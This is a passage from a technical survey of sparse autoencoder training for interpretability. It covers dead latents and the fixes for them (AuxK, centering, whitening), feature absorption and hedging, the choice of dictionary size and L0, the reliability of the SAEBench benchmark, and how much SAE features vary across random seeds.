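Errors in a written recipe can be equally hard to notice. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, corrected the formula for the range of the random starting weights from ±1/n to ±1/√n. For activations with n = 4,096 entries, a reader who copied the first version would have started with weights 64 times too small.

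Ghost gradients helped in Anthropic's early training setup on small models, but the advantage disappeared as the setup changed. In February, Anthropic said that they were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in initial experiments. In March, after other changes and bug fixes, it could "no longer see meaningful improvements" from several of its earlier interventions, and it pointed readers of the ghost-gradient posts to this update. By April, Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. The April recipe also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, and it is unclear which of its changes made the revival methods unnecessary.

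### AuxK

Gao and colleagues used a simpler relative of ghost gradients. For each input, the program takes the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of the error e. The loss becomes

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Because the encoder has already computed the values of the dead latents, AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

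Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small. Their two main countermeasures were to use AuxK and to initialize each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, so that a latent initially responds to the direction it writes. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

AuxK does nothing for a latent whose value is negative on every input, because the usual implementation applies ReLU to dead latents too. It works well when few latents are in that state. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model of data from the IceCube neutrino detector, after subtracting the mean from each entry of the activations and dividing by its standard deviation. Without AuxK, 286 of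 the 1,024 latents (28%) ended up dead, while none did with AuxK at any strength they tried. Reconstruction quality hardly changed, so the dead latents could not have been detected from the reconstruction score alone.

### Why AlphaFold3 differs from GPT-2

Simon, Adams and Zou trained SAEs with identical architectures, settings and auxiliary losses on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from more than 80% in early layers to less than 20% in later ones. They first suspected that unusual activations were disrupting training, but found that most of the latents were dead before the first training step. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, their 2026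 ICML paper, explains why.

In the layers where most latents die, a few entries of the activation vector have large and nearly constant values for every token. (The massive activations discussed earlier appear at only a few tokens.) These entries make the mean activation μ long compared with the variation around it. When biases start at zero, a latent's value splits into two parts:

$$z = w\cdot x = \underbrace{w\cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w\cdot (x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

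A latent's shift, the dot product of its encoder vector with the mean activation, is the same for every input. Only its signal, the dot product with the activation's deviation from the mean, depends on the input. Suppose the mean is (10, 0) and every activation lies within 1 of it. A latent with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) has a shift of 6 and a signal between −1 and 1, so it fires on every input. One with encoder vector (−0.6, 0.8) has a shift of −6 and never fires. Only latents roughly at right angles to the mean, such as (0, 1), can fire on some inputs and not others.

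Simon, Adams and Zou measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the activation's entries. For randomly chosen encoder vectors, γ is the size of a typical shift relative to a typical signal. The number of entries cancels out, so the ratio can be compared between small and large networks. The shape of the mean does not matter either. One entry with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten entries with means of 316.

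### Predicting the death rate

Measure shifts and signals in units of the typical signal. A random latent's shift is then γZ, where Z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across 100,000 test inputs, the largest signal will be about 4.26. A latent is *dead-by-ReLU* if even that signal can't lift it above zero, that is, if γZ + 4.26 is negative. Writing Φ(a) for the share of the bell curve below a, the expected share of such latents is

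$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

A TopK SAE demands more, because a latent must be among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is high, the signals are too small to change the ranking much, so nearly the same k latents win every time. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the winners are the top 0.78%, which means that Z must exceed 2.42 for a latent to win on its shift alone. A latent is *dead-by-TopK* if its largest signal can't lift it over that bar, so that γZ + 4.26 is less than 2.42γ:

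$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(2.42-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

For γ = 3, the first formula gives Φ(−1.42), or 8%, and the second gives Φ(1.00), or 84%. Other values follow in the same way:

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Dead-by-TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents in the middle one. The last column's entry for γ = 1 is rough, because the TopK formula assumes that shifts dominate and is accurate only for γ above about 3. At very large γ, the half of the latents that point away from the mean never exceed zero, and only the 64 that point most closely along it ever fire. Those 64 fire on every input, so they don't show how one input differs from another.

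AlphaFold3's activations have a γ of about 15, and 99% of the latents in an untrained SAE were dead on them, close to the predicted 98%. On artificial activations generated with a chosen γ, the death rate rose with γ every time. Raising γ by lengthening the mean gave the same curve as raising it by narrowing the variation, so the death rate depends on their ratio and not on either alone.

They then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 networks that process language, images, proteins or DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for dead-by-TopK and 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU, where 1 would mean that both rank the combinations in the same order. The formulas were not fitted to the data, and some of their predictions were off. For example, some layers in ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted, because rare inputs produced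 signals of about 8 units instead of 4.26 and activated latents that would otherwise have been dead.

The correlation also depends on how γ is measured. The researchers normalized each token before computing γ, because tokens with very large activation norms inflate σ. Without this step, the correlation within the large vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which would suggest that a higher γ protects latents from dying.

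### Why training is slow to repair the damage

These formulas describe an SAE before training. Many dead latents recover during training, and whether one does depends on how it died. In GPT-2's worst layer, a third of latents start dead, yet Simon, Adams and Zou could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

Dead-by-TopK latents usually recover quickly. The latents that TopK selects at first learn to reconstruct the mean and then reduce their activations, which lowers the activation other latents need to be selected. In experiments with artificial data at γ = 20, nearly all of this recovery happened in the first 200,000 steps.

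Dead-by-ReLU latents can revive only if the bias changes. The SAEs in these experiments subtract a bias vector from each activation before encoding it, so the shift disappears once that bias equals μ. When the researchers froze the bias, these latents stayed dead permanently. When they let it learn, it moved toward μ slowly. At γ of 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

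The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, which is large when the mean is large, but the gradient for the bias is not. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does, and little error then remains to move the bias further. With all the latents frozen, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it covered only 87% after a million steps.

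Recovery time thus depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and both start with about 98% of latents dead. But the mean is 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead, and ESM3 had 83%. (AlphaFold3's lower figure of 72% comes from the comparison with GPT-2.)

These dynamics explain AuxK's mixed record. When the TopK bar falls, some latents sink below zero and become dead-by-ReLU. These new deaths cancelled half of the TopK recovery at γ = 20 and almost all of it at γ = 30. AuxK gives a gradient to dead latents that still have positive values, which keeps them from sinking. This nearly eliminated the new deaths up to γ = 20. Above γ = 25, the bar falls too steeply for this to work, and most of the dead-by-ReLU latents were so from the start. AuxK gives those latents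 no gradient, and it does not make the bias learn faster. Ghost gradients also failed on these latents, probably because the exponential function has a tiny slope when z is far below zero (about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = −20).

### Starting the bias at the center

The direct fix is to set the bias to the center of the activations before training, which is usually what mean-centering means in an SAE. This removes the shift from every latent at once. Bricken et al. and Gao et al. already did this, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe started its biases at zero. Simon, Adams and Zou's analysis helps explain why both practices could work, since centering changes little on networks with a low γ, such as GPT-2.

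On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centering, about 25% with AuxK and close to zero with centering. Simon, Adams and Zou then checked whether the additional live latents were useful. They counted how many of 187 biological concepts used as protein labels in the SwissProt database had at least one matching latent. A match required an F1 score above 0.7, where F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

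| Dictionary size | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centering the smallest dictionary, which had 2,048 latents, raised the number of concepts it found from 61 to 100. Quadrupling its size to 8,192 latents without centering raised the number only to 73.

An SAE with fewer dead latents is not always better. Normalizing each token with LayerNorm reduced the share of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but that SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentered SAE, in which 75% of latents were dead. On AlphaFold3 and the DNA model Evo1, centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired per input, ten times the target.

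The choice of center can matter as much as the decision to center. The ordinary mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, so a few tokens with huge activations can pull it far from the typical token. The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances, which makes it much less sensitive to those tokens. The two nearly coincided on 15 of the 19 networks. But on one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% of latents were dead before training without centering, 88.3% with the ordinary mean, and none with the geometric median. A paper that mentions only "mean-centering" may therefore omit a setting that strongly affects how many latents are dead.

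Centering also can't prevent training itself from killing latents. An SAE on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no dead latents, but about 80% of its latents died under a strong L1 penalty. Offsets probably don't explain the 90% dead latents that Gao and colleagues reported on GPT-2 either, because their standard setup started the bias at the geometric median. Their dictionary was about 250 times as large as those in the comparison with AlphaFold3, and they found that the share of dead latents grew with dictionary size.

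### Evo1 and whitening

Centering eliminated the deaths caused by offsets in every network tested, but Evo1 had a second problem. In the layer studied, 99% of the variance in the 4,096-dimensional activations lies along four directions. Centering reduced the share of latents dead before training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

This concentration causes dead latents under TopK even when every shift is zero. A latent's signal varies widely only if its encoder vector lines up with one of the few high-variance directions. The other latents produce small values that rarely reach the top k. Many of them also follow the same variation as the selected latents with a smaller amplitude, so they peak on the same inputs and still miss the top k.

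PCA whitening, which gives every direction equal variance, reduced the share of latents that were dead before training to zero on Evo1 and every other network in the study. Rescaling each entry of the activation separately still left 49% of Evo1's latents dead, because the entries remained correlated. But whitening also makes directions with a thousandth of the original variance count as much in the loss as the largest ones, which fits the rise in total error that Delisle and Tan measured.

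Another method, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the latents inside the high-variance directions without changing the data. On Evo1 it prevented deaths only when the researchers restricted the latents to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou recommend centering by default, and whitening when the effective number of directions in the activations falls below about 2% of the activation dimension. Besides Evo1, the activations also fell below this threshold in the first layer of four other networks, where 21–26% of latents were dead before training even with centering.

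### Claims that a network lacks a concept

A researcher who trained only the uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents on ESM3 would find 73 of the 187 concepts and might conclude that ESM3 does not represent the other 114. That conclusion would be wrong for at least 54 of them, because the centered SAE of the same size found 127 concepts in the same model.

The 60 concepts that the centered SAE missed may still be present in ESM3. The test counted a concept as found only if a single latent matched it with an F1 score above 0.7, so it could miss a concept spread over several latents. The list of concepts also favored SAEs, because the researchers had kept only those that latents from another protein model had already matched at least moderately well.

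Dead latents also complicate comparisons between networks or layers. If SAEs find fewer concepts in ESM3's early layers than in its later ones, the early layers may represent fewer concepts, or more latents may have died there. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs the number of live latents at each layer and, ideally, a second comparison in which centering or whitening has made the death rates similar.

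Dead latents do much less harm to claims that a network represents something than to claims that it doesn't. A latent that reliably detects a protein feature on new data is evidence that the activations represent that feature, even if three quarters of the dictionary is dead. A claim of absence needs a test that doesn't depend on which latents survived, such as a linear probe trained on the activations. If the probe detects the concept and no latent does, the information is in the network and the SAE has missed it.

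## Changing the dictionary size and the sparsity level

Even a well-centered SAE with no dead latents depends on its trainers' choice of how many latents it has and how many of them fire at once. Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats dictionary size as a setting and the number of features as a separate unknown.

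### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, broad latents tend to break up into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. One of their smaller SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar split inside one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase l and another on tokens starting with a capital L. This split does little harm, since both latents are easy to understand.

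Absorption is more troublesome. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent, zeroing it had no significant effect.

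A small example shows why training produces this. Let (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the meaning of "short". Most S words then have the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). The SAE we would like has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short" with a value of 1. Here is an alternative:

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Value on other S words | Value on "short" |
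|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

This SAE also reconstructs everything perfectly, but only one latent fires on "short", and the sum of activations on that word falls from 2 to 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on L0 therefore favor this SAE. Latent 1 now fires on words that start with S, except "short".

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature appears only when another is present. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The SAE still learned the third and fourth features correctly.

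To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for tokens whose first letter a probe identified correctly but for which none of that letter's latents activated. They counted a case as absorption if another latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate rose as dictionaries grew and as L0 fell, and every SAE they tested showed some absorption. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the letter's main latent still activates weakly.

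At low L0, first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. Raising L0 made them catch more cases but also give more false alarms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduced this trade-off on artificial data. The passages on which a latent fires most strongly do not show the cases it misses, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a latent to flag every instance of bias or deception.

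### Too few latents

Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Unlike absorption, this mixing comes from reconstruction error.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same two directions, and "short" makes up a fifth of all S words. If the latent's decoder vector is (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs the other S words perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on "short", for an average of 0.20. Tilting the vector to (0.97, 0.23) raises the error on the other words to 0.05 but lowers it to 0.55 on "short", so the average falls to 0.15. Training therefore pushes the latent toward the tilted vector, which matches neither feature. In a toy SAE with the same proportions, the trained latent's component along the second feature was about a quarter of its component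 along the first, as this calculation predicts.

If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented mixing when two features were merely positively correlated, because a mixed latent would fire on extra inputs. It did not prevent mixing when the features were hierarchical or negatively correlated.

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE and made a copy with 64 additional latents. They then trained both versions on another 250 million tokens and compared their original decoder vectors. If the original latents had contained no part of the features that the new latents learned, adding the new latents should not have moved the original vectors. The researchers measured hedging as how far those vectors moved along the new latents' directions, minus the movement along 64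 random directions.

On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries ranging from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell as dictionaries grew but never reached zero. It was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. A separate case study added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to fire on CSS stylesheets in HTML. Of the original latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction was a latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to stylesheets.

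| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | The pressure to be sparse | Reconstruction error |
| What the dictionary holds | A latent for each feature | A latent for only one of them |
| What goes wrong | A general latent misses some cases | A latent includes parts of other features |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Dictionary size that makes it worse | Larger | Smaller |

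### Is there a right size?

Early work raised the possibility that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this idea. By "canonical" they mean a set of units that is unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty and 300 million tokens each. Five of them show the trend:

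| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Prediction score recovered, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The error was still falling at the largest size, so these measures give no natural place to stop.

Leask and colleagues' first method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent. It can still replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

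Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by cosine similarity. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counted as novel if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

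Adding the larger SAE's novel latents and then swapping in its reconstruction latents converted a 768-latent SAE into a 12,288-latent one step by step. The additions raised L0, while the swaps lowered it on average because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both steps reduced reconstruction error on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but some latents in the larger ones were finer or sparser versions of what the smaller ones already had.

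Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests a third effect of size, called composition. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes independently, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each color and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only the "blue square" latent. This is sparser, but it hides that the model represents color and shape separately.

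To test whether latents in large dictionaries are compositions, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents.

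The two experiments give good evidence that neither small nor large SAEs are canonical, but they don't show that the smaller units are the fundamental ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the researchers had to choose its size and sparsity too. They also set the similarity threshold by judgment, and lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma. The study covered two language models and no SAEs with millions of latents.

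### Choosing a size by budget

Another approach is to choose the size that gives the lowest loss for the available compute. With other settings fixed, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. In April 2024, Anthropic varied both on a four-layer transformer and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Developers use the same kind of analysis, called scaling laws, to decide how large a language model to train. This procedure can't be used to choose λ, because losses with different values of λ are not comparable. Anthropic also cautioned that, at large enough scale, a lower loss may no longer mean that the latents are more useful.

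The procedure answers a practical question but provides little information about L0. In the Anthropic case mentioned earlier, where L0 fell by 30% while the loss barely changed, the two SAEs took the same compute to train because one had half the latents and trained for twice as long. Yet one would look much better than the other on the usual plot of error against L0. A paper that compares SAE types on such a plot could be reporting a difference caused by training length rather than SAE type.

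An SAE's final L0 can also differ from its target. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to image-generating diffusion transformers, used short pilot runs to choose settings within a common sparsity range, but L0 varied after full training. Comparisons should therefore use each SAE's final L0.

### Setting L0 too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that training with the wrong L0 produces the wrong latents. Most papers instead treat L0 as a tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity, with no correct value.

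The researchers generated artificial activations from five features at right angles to one another. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so an input contained two on average. One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and initialized another SAE at the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of A. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the latents gained a negative component of A instead.

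This resembles hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total. When A is present but its latent can't fire, the SAE can lower its expected error by mixing some of A into the latents that do fire. Since most pairs of topics rarely occur together, the researchers expect negative mixing to be common in language models. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

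A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. The researchers trained one SAE with an L0 of 5 and built another by hand from the true features, limited to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the hand-built one 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would mean discarding the correct SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. Some small change always reduces the error, so better initialization cannot solve the problem.

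An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many stayed correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

For real language models, the researchers needed an indirect sign that L0 is wrong. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder vectors should point in more similar directions. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors:

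$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and probes trained on a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200. Public SAEs very often have an L0 under 100, so the researchers conclude that most of them are too sparse.

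The argument that a low L0 *can* corrupt latents is strong, because the toy experiments and the proof agree. The figure of 200 is much less certain. On one Gemma layer, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers consider it better for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that the same L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU may have done better than BatchTopK at high L0 because it has a separate threshold for each latent. In the toy model, JumpReLU training also settled close to the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

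### How rankings change with the test

If low error can accompany wrong latents, researchers need other tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They scored each SAE on eight metrics:

| Metric | Test | Main result on Gemma 2 2B |
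|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text | BatchTopK best and ReLU worst at L0 below 100 |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent and predict where it fires | Scores generally rise with dictionary size |
| Sparse probing | Classify text using only the few latents that best match a concept | Matryoshka best at usual L0; large ReLU SAEs best with one latent at L0 above 200 |
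| Absorption | Look for missed cases in first-letter latents | Worse with size, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that its language stays French | Matryoshka best; higher L0 helps |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions | Matryoshka best and improves with size; most others get worse |
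| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero one class's latents and check that other classes' classifiers still work | Matryoshka best at usual L0; scores favor L0 above 400 |
| Unlearning | Push biology latents to negative values and check that other knowledge survives | ReLU about as good as the rest |

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics at an L0 of 40 to 200, but they reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK. They would have ranked fifth of seven at low L0 if judged only on error and sparsity. They often lost their lead above an L0 of 200. Their advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly.

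No single L0 was best on every test. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at about 200. The recommendations differ partly because Karvonen and colleagues balance several tests, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on probing and c_dec.

A sweep in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also shows how reconstruction can be misleading. On Pythia-160M, with L0 near 32 and a dictionary four times the activation's dimension, a Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction, capturing 96% of the variance against 90% for TopK. But 874 of its latents duplicated others, compared with 15 for TopK and none for Matryoshka.

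The SAEBench scores also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the evaluations on one fixed SAE with five random seeds. TPP with 50 latents averaged 0.094, and scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

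Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, training each with three seeds. On several metrics, a different SAE scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across very different SAEs but only 0.08 across these similar ones. SAEBench's large gaps between SAE types are therefore more trustworthy than its small ones, and Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing is more trustworthy than its lead on SCR and TPP. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

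### Using several sizes together

If no dictionary size is correct, researchers can choose one that suits their purpose, as two studies outside language models did. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) tested several sizes on networks that represent images as functions of position. Reconstruction barely improved beyond 2,048 latents, but latents responded to smaller and smaller areas of the image as the dictionary grew to 8,192. The researchers chose 4,096. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, they chose a dictionary 16 times the activation's dimension. A dictionary half that size gave broad, tangled latents, and one twice that size gave fragmented latents, many of them dead.

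Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task. One can also argue that a family of dictionaries is useful as a whole, with small ones for broad concepts and large ones for details. This argument works well for splitting, since "starts with L" and "starts with a capital L" can both be accurate descriptions. It works less well for absorption and hedging, because "starts with S, unless the word is short" is wrong at any level of detail.

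Comparing SAEs of different sizes can expose errors in interpreting any one of them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of several sizes for a language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who had only the larger SAE might conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

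Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. The one trained on Gemma 2 2B had five nested parts, from 2,048 latents to 65,536. Each smaller part has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it, which reduces the training advantage of absorption, where a general latent doesn't fire on cases that a more specialized latent covers. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

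Besides taking longer to train, Matryoshka SAEs hedge more because their inner parts are narrow SAEs. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues reduced this by giving the smaller parts less weight in the loss. When each part counted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, results on sparse probing, splitting and TPP all improved over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But a single weight for each part can't always cancel both hedging and absorption for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

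## Retraining with only the random seed changed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by the seed. If its latents were simply the language model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations with only the seed changed should learn the same latents, though in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that most latents in one run had no counterpart in the other.

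### Counting shared latents

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

To compare two runs, one first has to pair up their latents, since latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose run A has latents a₁ and a₂, run B has b₁ and b₂, and their decoder vectors have these similarities:

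| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Matching each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B would assign b₁ to both a₁ and a₂. A one-to-one pairing must also use b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total similarity of 1.20, while pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns the second pairing.

Paulo and Belrose ran the pairing algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two training runs shared 42% of their latents. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same share, so the result does not depend on the pairing algorithm, although cosine similarity has weaknesses of its own. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared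 only 30%. The figures are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026.

The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, 58% of latents had no match in the other SAE. With nine, about 35% still appeared in only one. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

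Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose scored them with a version of automated interpretability in which guessing scores 0.5. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. In the first SAE, for example, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations.

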